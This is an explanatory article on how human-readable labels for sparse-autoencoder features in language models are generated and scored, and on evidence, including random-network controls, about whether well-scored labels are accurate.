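# Whether human-readable labels for learned features stay accurate in practical interpretability work

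## What are learned features, and what does a label on one claim?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs, by examining the numbers it computes along the way. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers called activations. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, the main list that runs from layer to layer (the residual stream) holds 2,304 numbers per token. These numbers come with no explanation of what they mean, so much of the field's work is finding units in this activity that people can understand and giving each one a short label in ordinary language, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code". People who inspect a model this way mostly read the labels rather than the numbers, so a wrong label can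 lead them to wrong conclusions.

### From neurons to features

A single neuron, which is one number in one layer, is often a poor unit to label, even though it is the obvious choice. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and no short label fits it.

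The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own weighted combination of neurons. This can work because few concepts are present at any one token. Training a network to avoid superposition does not give each neuron a single meaning, and Bricken and colleagues explain why with a small calculation. Their example has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common, mutually exclusive inputs A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts that case perfectly and has to guess among three options otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the network guesses between two options every time, for a lower loss of ln 2, about 0.69.

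Researchers therefore leave the model as it is and decompose its activations afterwards. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The matrices W and the offsets b are learned, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The vector f(x) has many more entries than x. Each entry is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction, the pattern it adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimizes the difference between x̂ and x plus a penalty on feature activity, so most entries are zero for any given token. Later SAEs replace ReLU with a rule that keeps only the k largest entries or sets entries below a learned threshold to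 zero. A transcoder has the same structure but learns to predict the output of one of the model's computing blocks from that block's input, so its features describe a step of the computation.

The dictionaries are large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model from the AI company Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

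The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few parts, not meaningful features. Templeton and colleagues concede that this is only a proxy for interpretability and that the field has no clear ground truth to optimise. McDougall and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" to avoid confusing them with the concepts the model is supposed to represent. A label can fail because the explainer described a clean feature badly, or because the feature itself mixes several concepts, in which case a better explainer would not help much.

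### How a feature gets its label

People cannot label millions of features by hand. Instead, a program runs a large body of text through the model and records where each feature is most strongly active. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the text used for the SAEs of the earlier Gemma Scope release consisted of 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each. That is about 4.7 million tokens, so a feature that fires on one token in a million would fire only about five times.

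The program then gives the top-activating examples to an explainer, a language model instructed to find the pattern in them. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which studies an SAE variant trained on several activation sites at once, describes a typical setup. GPT-4o receives ten tokens on which the feature is strongest and fifteen on which it is at zero, each with five tokens of context on either side. It must answer in fewer than 20 words and may not list alternative explanations. The prompt in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also includes the output tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. It calls for fragments without hedging, and for a specific entity rather than a broad category when the promoted tokens point to one. These rules make labels quick to read, but they also remove any sign of uncertainty, so someone who later reads the label "cities"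 cannot tell whether the pattern was clear or the label was the best of several guesses.

Five tokens of context may also be too few. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and traced what made them fire. The preceding eight tokens accounted well for a neuron's activity only in the first three layers. This result may not carry over exactly to SAE features, but an explainer given a narrow window will have trouble describing anything that depends on the start of a paragraph.

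A feature's label can change completely depending on the evidence used to write it. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, compares two labelling methods on the same transcoder features of Gemma-2-2B. The explainer labelled one feature as a mix of locations, political words and code when it was given only top-activating examples, but as "cities" when it was also given the output tokens that the feature promotes. Another feature's label changed from "citation numbers" to "say 8", because the token after each peak of activity was always an 8. Lin presents the new labels as corrections. "Say 8" probably is one, but "cities" is less clearly so, because the old label describes what the feature is active on and "cities" describes what it makes the model more likely to write, so they could both be true. Lin also acknowledges that automatic labelling often fails.

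The finished label goes into a database. The largest public one is Neuronpedia, an open-source platform where users can search more than 50 million features and other directions, either by the meaning of the label or by running their own text through a model. Each entry shows the label, the top-activating examples, the output tokens most affected, how often the feature is active, and a box for live tests. For example, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled one Gemma-2-2B feature on Neuronpedia with the single word "explains". The research group EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that its pipeline could label 1.5 million GPT-2 features for about $1,300, or less than a tenth of a cent each, compared with around $200,000 for earlier methods. When labels are this cheap to produce, a person will have read few of them before someone relies on them.

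When people search for features by label, a bad label is easy to miss because it keeps the right feature out of the results. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected groups of features that were active together while Gemma 2 2B answered questions about countries. None of the groups from the prompts about Spain had a Neuronpedia label that mentioned Spain, and some groups for the word "beautiful" contained features with labels about Scotland. Yet when the researchers suppressed one country's group and amplified another's, the model switched to the second country's facts in about 96% of cases, so the groups did represent the countries. Deng and colleagues attribute the mismatched labels to polysemantic features, but someone searching for "Spain" could not easily tell that problem from poor labels on sound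 features.

### Labels on groups

A concept often spreads over several features, and a diagram with hundreds of them is hard to read, so researchers also label groups. They form the groups in different ways:

- **By similar direction.** Templeton and colleagues measured the angle between feature directions. Close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature they found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, with Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further out.
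- **By similar activation.** Deng and colleagues linked features in neighbouring layers whose activity across a prompt correlated above 0.9, after discarding features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text.
- **By similar role in one computation.** An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that contributed to one output and of how they influenced one another. Arora and colleagues recorded how much each input token drove a feature and how much the feature pushed each candidate output, and merged features with similar records into "supernodes", a step that researchers had previously done by hand.

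*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) reports that features that fire together within documents also tend to have directions that lie close together, with code and mathematics features forming one visible region. Similarity of role in a computation is narrower, since two features can do the same job in one prompt and different jobs in the next. Labeling a group of features also implies that they belong together.

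### Four claims in one label

The best-known labelled feature is probably the one Templeton and colleagues labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", number 31,164,353 in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. A reader will normally assume that the feature is active when the bridge comes up, is inactive otherwise, pushes the model's output towards the bridge, and does all this even on text nobody looked at when writing the label. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

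The best evidence concerns whether the text refers to the bridge when the feature is active. The top 20 examples all did, but the researchers also drew about 1,000 activations of varying strength and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well the label fitted each passage, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). Passages with strong activations consistently scored high. Weak activations also occurred on passages about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. Templeton and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that activation strength reflects the model's confidence, that the SAE separates features imperfectly, and that the label is slightly off, but the grades can't show which is right.

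A feature's activity on unrelated text matters more when the concept in its label is rare. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data and 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. If the feature was active on every Arabic token, it was active on 0.13/0.81, or 0.16%, of all tokens, and about 0.03% of all tokens were false alarms. So a feature can be inactive on 99.97% of unrelated text and still be responding to something else about one time in five when it is active. The share of Arabic rose from 25% at the weakest activations to 98% at the strongest, which is a good reason to check how strongly a feature is active before trusting its label.

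It is harder to establish whether the feature is active whenever the bridge comes up. Measuring this requires a fair sample of texts about the bridge, and Templeton and colleagues say they had trouble producing such samples for any concept. They also note that a feature may represent something narrower than its label and so miss many texts that the label covers. As a basic check, they ran the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge through the model in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. This feature had the highest average activation of any feature in each of these languages. The Arabic feature, by contrast, missed some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-" (the definite article), where a different Arabic feature fired instead.

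To test the bridge feature's effect on output, the researchers fixed it at ten times its highest observed activation, and Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had chosen the label from texts where the feature was active, so intervening where it was inactive was a real test of the label. But ten times the maximum is far outside normal use, so the result is better evidence of what the feature can do when forced than of what it contributes at ordinary strength.

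The translations gave some evidence that the bridge feature's label holds beyond its examples. Images gave more, since the feature also fired on them although the SAE had trained only on text. Another Sonnet feature shows how such checks can change a label. It fired on a misspelt variable name in Python, so "typo in Python" would have fitted that first example. The researchers then found that it also fired on typos in C and Scheme, but not in English prose, and that it fired on division by zero and invalid inputs. They settled on a label covering a broad range of errors in code, but said they had not shown that the feature covers all of them.

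Both teams acknowledge that they picked these features because they were easy to check. Most features have not been tested this thoroughly. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat a feature description as a hypothesis and rank the support for it. Support is weak if the label rests only on selected activating examples. Correct predictions on unseen positive and negative examples raise it to moderate. Stronger support requires hard negatives (inputs that resemble the activating ones but leave the feature inactive) and evidence that the label does not fit similar features equally well. A label that the pipeline has just generated ranks lowest on this scale, and the next section examines how much scoring strengthens its support.

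### Benchmarks and real inspection

Researchers use features in two quite different situations, and labels matter far more in one than in the other. In a benchmark task, someone fixes the concept in advance. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, describes the usual procedure, which is to collect texts that show the concept and texts that do not, run both sets through the SAE, and keep the features whose average activation differs most. The team uses SAE features in a similar way to detect toxic text. The label hardly matters in these tasks because the examples define the concept. The answers are known and the two sets are often of similar size, so the error rate will reveal whether a feature tracks the wrong thing.

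In open-ended inspection, researchers start from the features and see what they reveal. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to forget a word, which a model of this kind cannot do, and Sonnet replied that it had. Among the features active just before the reply, they noticed one labeled "internal conflicts and dilemmas". When they raised it to twice its maximum activation, the model produced the word and explained that it could not forget. They remark that they might not have thought to look for conflict in advance. The main attraction of labels is that they can help researchers notice something they weren't testing for.

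In the same case, the inspector had no ground truth for whether anything like a conflict was going on inside the model. The SAE's training data also lacked the chat format used for the question. Raising a different feature, which the researchers took to represent openness and honesty, also produced a truthful answer, so the intervention's success does not show that "internal conflict" was the right label. When they then asked Sonnet about itself, the active features included ones labelled for ghosts and souls, for insincere replies such as "I'm fine", and for AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. The researchers urge caution here, since a model might well use a feature about dangerous AI while explaining that it is trained to be harmless.

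If one label in twenty were wrong, a person reading 300 active features at a single token would see about fifteen wrong labels, and the strangest labels are the most likely to be noticed. Missing labels also mislead. Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the 34-million-feature dictionary, so someone who finds no feature for a concept has learned little about whether the model represents it. Li and colleagues designed their inspection tool with these problems in mind. Its users find a feature through its label, run their own sentences through the model to see whether the feature responds, and then steer with it to see whether the output changes as the label would suggest.

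## How are labels scored, and what does a high score show?

To score a label, researchers use it to predict something about the feature and measure how good the prediction is. The practice is older than labels written by language models. In Network Dissection (2017), Bau and colleagues took images in which people had marked the pixels that showed each concept, and compared these with the pixels on which a neuron in a vision model was strongly active. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, describe the score as an intersection over union (IoU). If A is the set of strongly active pixels and C the set of pixels that show the concept, then

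$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

A perfect score of 1 requires the two sets to be identical. The method only works for concepts that somebody has already marked, so it can't score a label for a concept that nobody anticipated.

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI replaced human annotators with a language model. GPT-4 wrote a label for each neuron of GPT-2, a much smaller OpenAI model. GPT-4 then used the label to predict how active the neuron would be on each token in a set of passages. The label's score was the correlation between predicted and real activity. Most later scoring methods are variants of this procedure that use less computation or test labels more strictly.

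### Four ways to score a label

The most widely used variants come from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024). The paper presents an open-source pipeline for labelling SAE features and compares several scores on the same labels.

Simulation is the procedure of Bills and colleagues. The judge sees the label and a passage, and predicts a number for each token. If a is the real activation on token t of passage s, and â the prediction, the simulation score is the Pearson correlation over all tokens of all passages pooled together:

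$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Correlation ignores scale, so a judge is not penalized if all its predictions are twice as high as they should be. The main drawback of simulation is cost. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and 100 passages per feature, Paulo and colleagues estimate $18,700 per 100,000 features if the judge predicts token by token, or $3,600 with a faster method that needs access to the judge's internal probabilities. They also argue that simulation requires more detail than necessary. An SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so most of its variation comes from whether it is active at all.

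In detection, which costs about $590 for the same number of features, the judge sees the label and five whole passages with nothing marked, and decides for each one whether it fits. Some of the passages activate the feature and the rest do not. With equal numbers of each, the score is the balanced accuracy:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{yes} \mid \text{feature active}) + P(\text{no} \mid \text{feature inactive})\big]$$

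Random guessing scores 0.5. Fuzzing uses the same formula and costs about the same to run, but the judge sees some tokens marked in each passage and decides whether those tokens fit the label.

The same label can score very differently on different tests. The pipeline labelled one Gemma 2 9B feature as verbs that link a subject to additional information. This label scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the judge could match a marked "is" to the description, but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing, because many passages contain such a verb. Another label, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The judge could easily distinguish a marked link from other marked text but could not predict where in the link the feature was active. A high fuzzing score may therefore show only that the label names the right kind of token.

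Intervention scoring concerns the feature's effect on what the model writes. The researchers let the model continue a prompt x twice, once normally and once while they raise the feature. The judge reads each continuation, and the score is how much more probable the label z becomes after the altered text i than after the normal text g:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i}\,\log p(z \mid i) - \mathbb{E}_{g}\,\log p(z \mid g)\Big]$$

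A strong enough push makes any feature look easy to describe, because the model ends up repeating a few words. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare scores only at equal strength, which they measure as the average divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the push. One feature they found made Gemma write words related to reputation, but its inputs had no simple description, and its ordinary label had a detection score of only 0.6. In the layer they tested, features with poor fuzzing scores had slightly better intervention scores on average. A low fuzzing score may therefore mean that the label was based on the feature's inputs when the pattern was in its outputs.

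On a test set of more than 500 features, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while randomly assigned labels scored 0.51 on both. A quarter of the labels scored below 0.63 on detection. The typical label is therefore informative but far from exact, even on a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages.

Paulo and colleagues also asked people to grade how well 81 labels fitted some 700 passages, on a scale from unrelated to fully descriptive. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these grades, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Two scores that need less compute did much worse. The one based on how much the label helps a model predict the passage reached 0.34, and the one based on the similarity of text embeddings reached 0.32. The agreement for fuzzing is encouraging, but the top grade only required that the label describe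 the active tokens, so a label that was much too broad could still receive it.

Scores also depend on which activations the test covers. For one feature, an explainer given only top-activating examples produced a label about buffers that separate or protect things, which scored 0.74 on detection. Given examples of all strengths, it produced a looser label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and that label scored 0.93. A test limited to the strongest activations would have hidden the first label's weakness. The wider sample does not always help. For a feature about food, it led to a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, while the label from the top examples scored 0.89.

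### Two checks on the scoring formulas

A score is only useful if it drops when the label gets worse. Oikarinen and colleagues examined whether the common formulas behave this way. They noticed that 19 published evaluation methods all compute the score from two lists, one of how active the feature is on each input and one of whether the concept is present in that input.

Oikarinen and colleagues' introductory example is a neuron that is active on pets, tested on six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall, the share of active images that fit the label, is 1 for "pet" but also for "animal", because every pet is an animal. Precision, the share of fitting images on which the neuron is active, is 1 for "pet" but also for "dog" and "cat". Only IoU scores "pet" above the other labels, with 1 against 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat". Oikarinen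 and colleagues use the names recall and precision this way because they treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron is active. Readers who think of the neuron as a detector for the concept would swap the two names.

The researchers turned this example into two general tests. The missing labels test takes a correct concept list and randomly deletes half of the entries that mark the concept as present, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test randomly adds such entries until there are twice as many, which imitates a label that is too broad. A formula passes if its score drops noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. The table shows the percentage of neurons whose score dropped noticeably, averaged over eight settings with vision and language models.

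| Formula | Too-narrow label lowers the score | Too-broad label lowers the score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active inputs that fit ("recall") | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails |
| Share of fitting inputs that activate ("precision") | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | Fails |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |
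| Correlation, uniform sample | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |

Of 18 metrics, only five passed: the three at the bottom of the table, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve. The others failed mostly on rare concepts. When a neuron was active on more than a tenth of the inputs, every formula except recall could detect a label that was too broad. As activity became rarer, the drop in score caused by such a label shrank towards zero for the failing formulas. This is a problem for scoring SAE features, because training pushes them to activate rarely.

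This problem affects both popular families of scores. Detection and fuzzing use balanced accuracy, which fails. Simulation uses correlation, which passes, but Bills and colleagues computed it on a mixture of top-activating and random passages, and it fails on such a mixture. In a separate experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues measured how reliably each formula ranked correct labels above incorrect ones for neurons whose meaning they knew, such as the output neurons of a classifier. Correlation on a uniform sample scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1, while correlation on the mixed sample scored 0.66.

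Random sampling can fail to test the label of a rare feature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a feature that is active on 0.01% of tokens, some of them mentions of Socrates and the rest mentions of Los Angeles. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of containing neither, which would leave the label untested. Researchers therefore oversample passages where the feature is active, but the usual scores do not correct for the oversampling.

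### Random negatives and broad labels

A label can be much too broad and still score well on a detection test. Suppose a feature is active on one passage in 1,000, and its label fits one passage in 100, including all those on which the feature is active. The label is ten times too broad. In a test with 100 active and 100 random inactive passages, a perfect judge says yes to all the active passages and wrongly says yes to about one inactive passage, because only about 0.9% of inactive passages fit the label. The expected score is about 99.5%, although the feature is inactive on nine out of ten passages that fit its label. An exactly correct label would score 100%, and a test of this size can't reliably distinguish the two.

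Paulo and colleagues acknowledge the weakness. Most features are active in less than 0.1% of the text, so random inactive passages will rarely contain the token a feature responds to. If a feature is active on the word "right" only in discussions of law, for example, the test can't distinguish it from a feature for "right" in general.

The remedy is to test labels on hard negatives, which are sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) select negatives by this similarity in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*. In the example above, if half of the negatives fitted the broad label, its expected score would drop from 99.5% to 75%. The paper reports that existing labels tend to be too broad and to fail to account for polysemantic features, and that its similarity-based test reveals biases in existing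 labelling methods.

Ma and colleagues change the labels as well as the test. Instead of a single phrase, they use a structured label with separate components, so the explainer can describe a feature that responds to more than one thing. A tree-based procedure then refines the label over several rounds. They found that the structured format and the refinement both improved the labels. Separate components also show more clearly than one broad, vague phrase that a feature is mixed, though the feature itself stays mixed.

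A label's score against hard negatives depends on how closely the negatives resemble the activating passages, so it does not estimate how the label performs on ordinary text. Two such scores are comparable only if the researchers chose the negatives in the same way. A later section covers a related test of whether the label distinguishes its feature from similar features.

### Points a judge can earn without the label

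A label may contribute little even to a score well above zero. The clearest example is SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes its procedure. The judge sees a label and 14 passages: two from the feature's strongest activations, two from its weaker ones and ten from random text. The score is the proportion of passages the judge classifies correctly. If none of the random passages activates the feature, a judge who always answers "none" scores 10/14, or 71%. A label that scores 75% on this test is therefore close to worthless, although 75% is typical on a balanced detection test.

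In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found less obvious clues in other test sets. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random GPT-2 features. The software had cut most activating passages so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. A rule that ignores the label and answers yes whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges, which had the labels. Inactive passages also carried more marks than activating ones, 3.6 on average against 1.9, and a rule that only counts marks reached 0.969.

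The stored records do not show which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks' positions from the pipeline's code. If the software had instead marked tokens in inactive passages at random, the middle-token rule would have scored 0.880, still above the judges' average. The number of marks does not depend on where they were placed.

Chen found a related problem in OpenAI's simulation data. On 400 neurons, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real activations. The files list each neuron's five top-activating passages first, and a rule that predicts activity throughout those five and nowhere else scores 0.227. A prediction based only on each passage's average activation, with no information about individual tokens, would score 0.288. A pooled correlation therefore reflects both how well the predictions identify which passages activate the neuron and how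 well they identify which tokens within them do. Chen recommends reporting the within-passage part separately.

None of this proves that judges use the clues. GPT-4 never saw the order of the passages, so it could not have used it. The middle-token clue pointed to the wrong answer in only 16 fuzzing items for each of three judges, and each judge answered at least 14 of them correctly. It is less clear whether the judges use the number of marks, since their accuracy tended to be higher on features where the counting rule also did well.

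Chen also built a cleaner test from ordinary web text, cut at random positions so that the middle token offered no clue. On 49 features, a commercial decision model called Jev reached a simulation score of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.194 and 0.019, so the labels clearly carry information. Jev scored higher on Neuronpedia's passages, averaging 0.478, but the features ranked similarly on both sets, with a correlation of 0.73. This suggests that scores can be somewhat trustworthy for ranking features, but their absolute level means little without a no-label baseline on the same passages. The next section covers another baseline, networks with random weights.

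### Scoring the feature without a label

All the scores so far depend on both the quality of the label and the clarity of the feature. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) removes the label to measure clarity alone. A judge sees five short passages, four of which activate the feature, and has to pick the intruder, which activates other features but not this one. The active tokens are highlighted in the four activating passages, and randomly selected tokens are highlighted in the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

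Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They found the intruder 64% of the time, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest tenth of activations. A third of the features scored above 80% and about one in seven below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. This is higher than any label score's correlation with human grades, but here the humans and the model did exactly the same task. For a smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was only 0.52. The human evidence is narrow because it comes from the people who designed the test.

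Comparing intruder and detection scores helps separate a bad label from a bad feature. If a judge can find the intruder but the label fails on detection, the feature has a recognisable pattern that the explainer missed. If both scores are low, a better explainer working from the same kind of passages probably won't help. Across the 105 features, human intruder scores correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing scores and 0.48 with detection scores. Highlighting may explain part of the gap, since the intruder and fuzzing tests use it and detection does not.

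Paulo and Belrose then gave the judge five passages that all activated the feature, four at one strength and one at another. If a feature had a single meaning and was either on or off, the judge could only guess which passage was the odd one out. When the weakest activation was mixed with four of the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B picked it out 51% of the time. Weak activations therefore often look different from strong ones, and a label written from the top examples may not describe the weak ones.

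The intruder test has the same weakness as tests that use random negatives. The intruder is usually about something unrelated, so a high score shows that the activating passages have something in common, but not what distinguishes them from similar passages that don't activate the feature.

### Rare concepts and small samples

In practice, an inspector who sees that a feature is active wants to know how likely it is that the concept in the label is really there. The answer depends on the base rate, meaning how often the concept occurs in the material. Take a feature that is active on 90% of passages with the concept and on 1% of passages without it. If the concept occurs in a fraction b of passages, Bayes' rule gives

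$$P(\text{concept} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{0.9\,b}{0.9\,b + 0.01\,(1-b)}$$

On a test set in which half the passages contain the concept, 98.9% of the feature's activations are correct. Suppose the inspector then searches a million real passages, of which one in 1,000 contains the concept. The feature is active on 900 of the 1,000 passages that contain it and on 9,990 of the 999,000 that do not. Only about 8% of its activations are now correct, although the feature and its label have not changed.

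A detection test can reveal this problem if its activating passages are a fair sample of everything that activates the feature in text like the text under inspection. The label would then fit only 8% of those passages, and the score would be about 54%. The test will miss the problem if it uses only the strongest activations, or if the concept is much more common in the scoring text than in the text under inspection. For example, if one scoring passage in ten contained the concept, the label would fit 91% of activations.

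The feature may still be useful at the lower figure. When it activates, the chance that a passage contains the concept rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 12, so a person has far less text to read. But the label alone is not enough to support a claim about a single passage.

Small test sets also make scores uncertain. If a judge classifies 80 of 100 passages correctly, a standard 95% confidence interval (Wilson's) for the label's true accuracy runs from about 71% to 87%, which covers most of the gap between a median label and a very good one. If a judge classifies 12 of SAEBench's 14 passages correctly, the interval runs from 60% to 96%.

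False alarms are even harder to measure. If a feature stays inactive on all 100 of the passages tested without the concept, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, only about 3% of activations in the example above would be correct. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% requires around 3,000 such passages without a false alarm, and even then only about half of the activations might be correct.

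Averages over many features are much more precise, and they work well for comparing one SAE or explainer with another, which is how researchers often use these scores. They are less informative about any particular label. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that average scores barely changed when the sample of passages or the body of text changed, while the set of top-scoring features could change almost completely, with an overlap close to chance. When the body of text changes, a feature's score may change because of a real property of the feature, such as being specific to one kind of document. Such a property is less likely to explain a change between two samples of the same text, so it is risky to pick features for close study by their score.

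An average also counts every feature equally, although a few features account for a disproportionate share of the model's activity. Zhang and Wang studied SAEs with dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features and found that, in the median SAE, the ten most frequently active features account for 7.8% of the total activation on an input. The features with the largest shares were also systematically harder to interpret. The labels an inspector sees most often may therefore be worse than average.

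### Which claims the scores test

Detection tests two of the four claims in a label: that the feature is active whenever the concept occurs, and that it is inactive otherwise. Activating passages test the second claim, because any that don't fit the label are false alarms. Inactive passages test the first, because any that do fit the label are misses, but random text contains so few potential misses that it barely tests this claim.

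| Score | Active whenever the concept occurs | Inactive otherwise | Pushes the output towards the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation on top and random passages | Weakly | Mainly for strong activations | No |
| Detection with random negatives | Weakly | Yes, if the passages cover all strengths | No |
| Fuzzing with random negatives | Weakly | Yes, but for the marked tokens only | No |
| Detection with hard negatives | Yes, near the boundary | Yes, if the passages cover all strengths | No |
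| Intervention scoring | No | No | Yes, at the strength used |
| Intruder detection | No label to test | No label to test | No |

Researchers score a label on passages they held back from the explainer, and their choice of passages affects how strongly the score supports the claim that the label holds on new text. They normally take these passages from the same dataset as the ones the explainer sees, so a good score supports the label on more text of that kind. The explainer can also see some of the test passages by mistake. Chen found that the current version of the pipeline from Paulo and colleagues reset its random number generator before drawing each set of examples, so the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test passages for every feature.

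## Do well-scored labels survive controls and human inspection?

Unless features from an untrained network get much lower detection scores, a high score is not evidence that a label describes something a model has learned. Researchers have tested this by randomizing either the language model or parts of the SAE, and label scores often stayed high. Others have asked experts to study the evidence for each feature and compared their verdicts with the scores.

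### Labels for a model that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. One was the model before training. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, in one case throughout the model and in the other everywhere except the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token. As a control in which labelling should fail, they also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word got a different vector every time it occurred.

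Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 sampled features from each SAE and then judged them, mainly by fuzzing. The score was the probability that the judge rated a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would score 0.5. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise case stayed near 0.5. Detection gave similar results. The random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that label scores separate a trained one-layer model from a random one.

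It may seem odd that a random network has features anyone can describe. One likely reason is that text is sparse before it reaches the network, since any passage contains only a few of the many possible words. Suppose an input is x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly zeros that records what is present and D turns this list into a dense vector. A layer of random weights W then produces

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

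The dense vector has changed but z has not, so an SAE may still be able to recover z. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

The paper prints a random sample of features, and those from the random models mostly respond to single words. One feature in the untrained model was active on "papers", whether the text was about abrasive papers or vehicle documents, and its label described the word's use for written documents. Another, in a randomized model, was active on "Stark", as in Starkville and Tony Stark, and its label described people or entities with authority over something. The "papers" label is roughly right about when its feature is active, so it could deserve a good score even though the model has learned nothing. The "Stark" label is wrong because the explainer misdescribed a very simple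 feature.

Heap and colleagues found a measure that separates the two kinds of model better. For each feature, they computed the share p_i of its activation that fell on each distinct token i in its top examples, and from these shares the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy H is zero for a feature that is active on only one token. It tended to stay low in the random models but rose from layer to layer in the trained models. The trained models also had features with both high entropy and a high score, meaning that one description fitted many different words. An inspector can check by eye whether a feature is active on only a single word, in which case its label offers little more than a text search for that word would.

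A LessWrong user answering the question *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reported that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers considered the results valid but partly explained by the labelling pipeline. Heap and colleagues allow that SAEs can find more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones, and they cite earlier work on chess in which the difference was considerable. A random network probably has less ready-made structure to pass on in chess, because a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare in the data in the way that a word is.

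### SAEs with random parts

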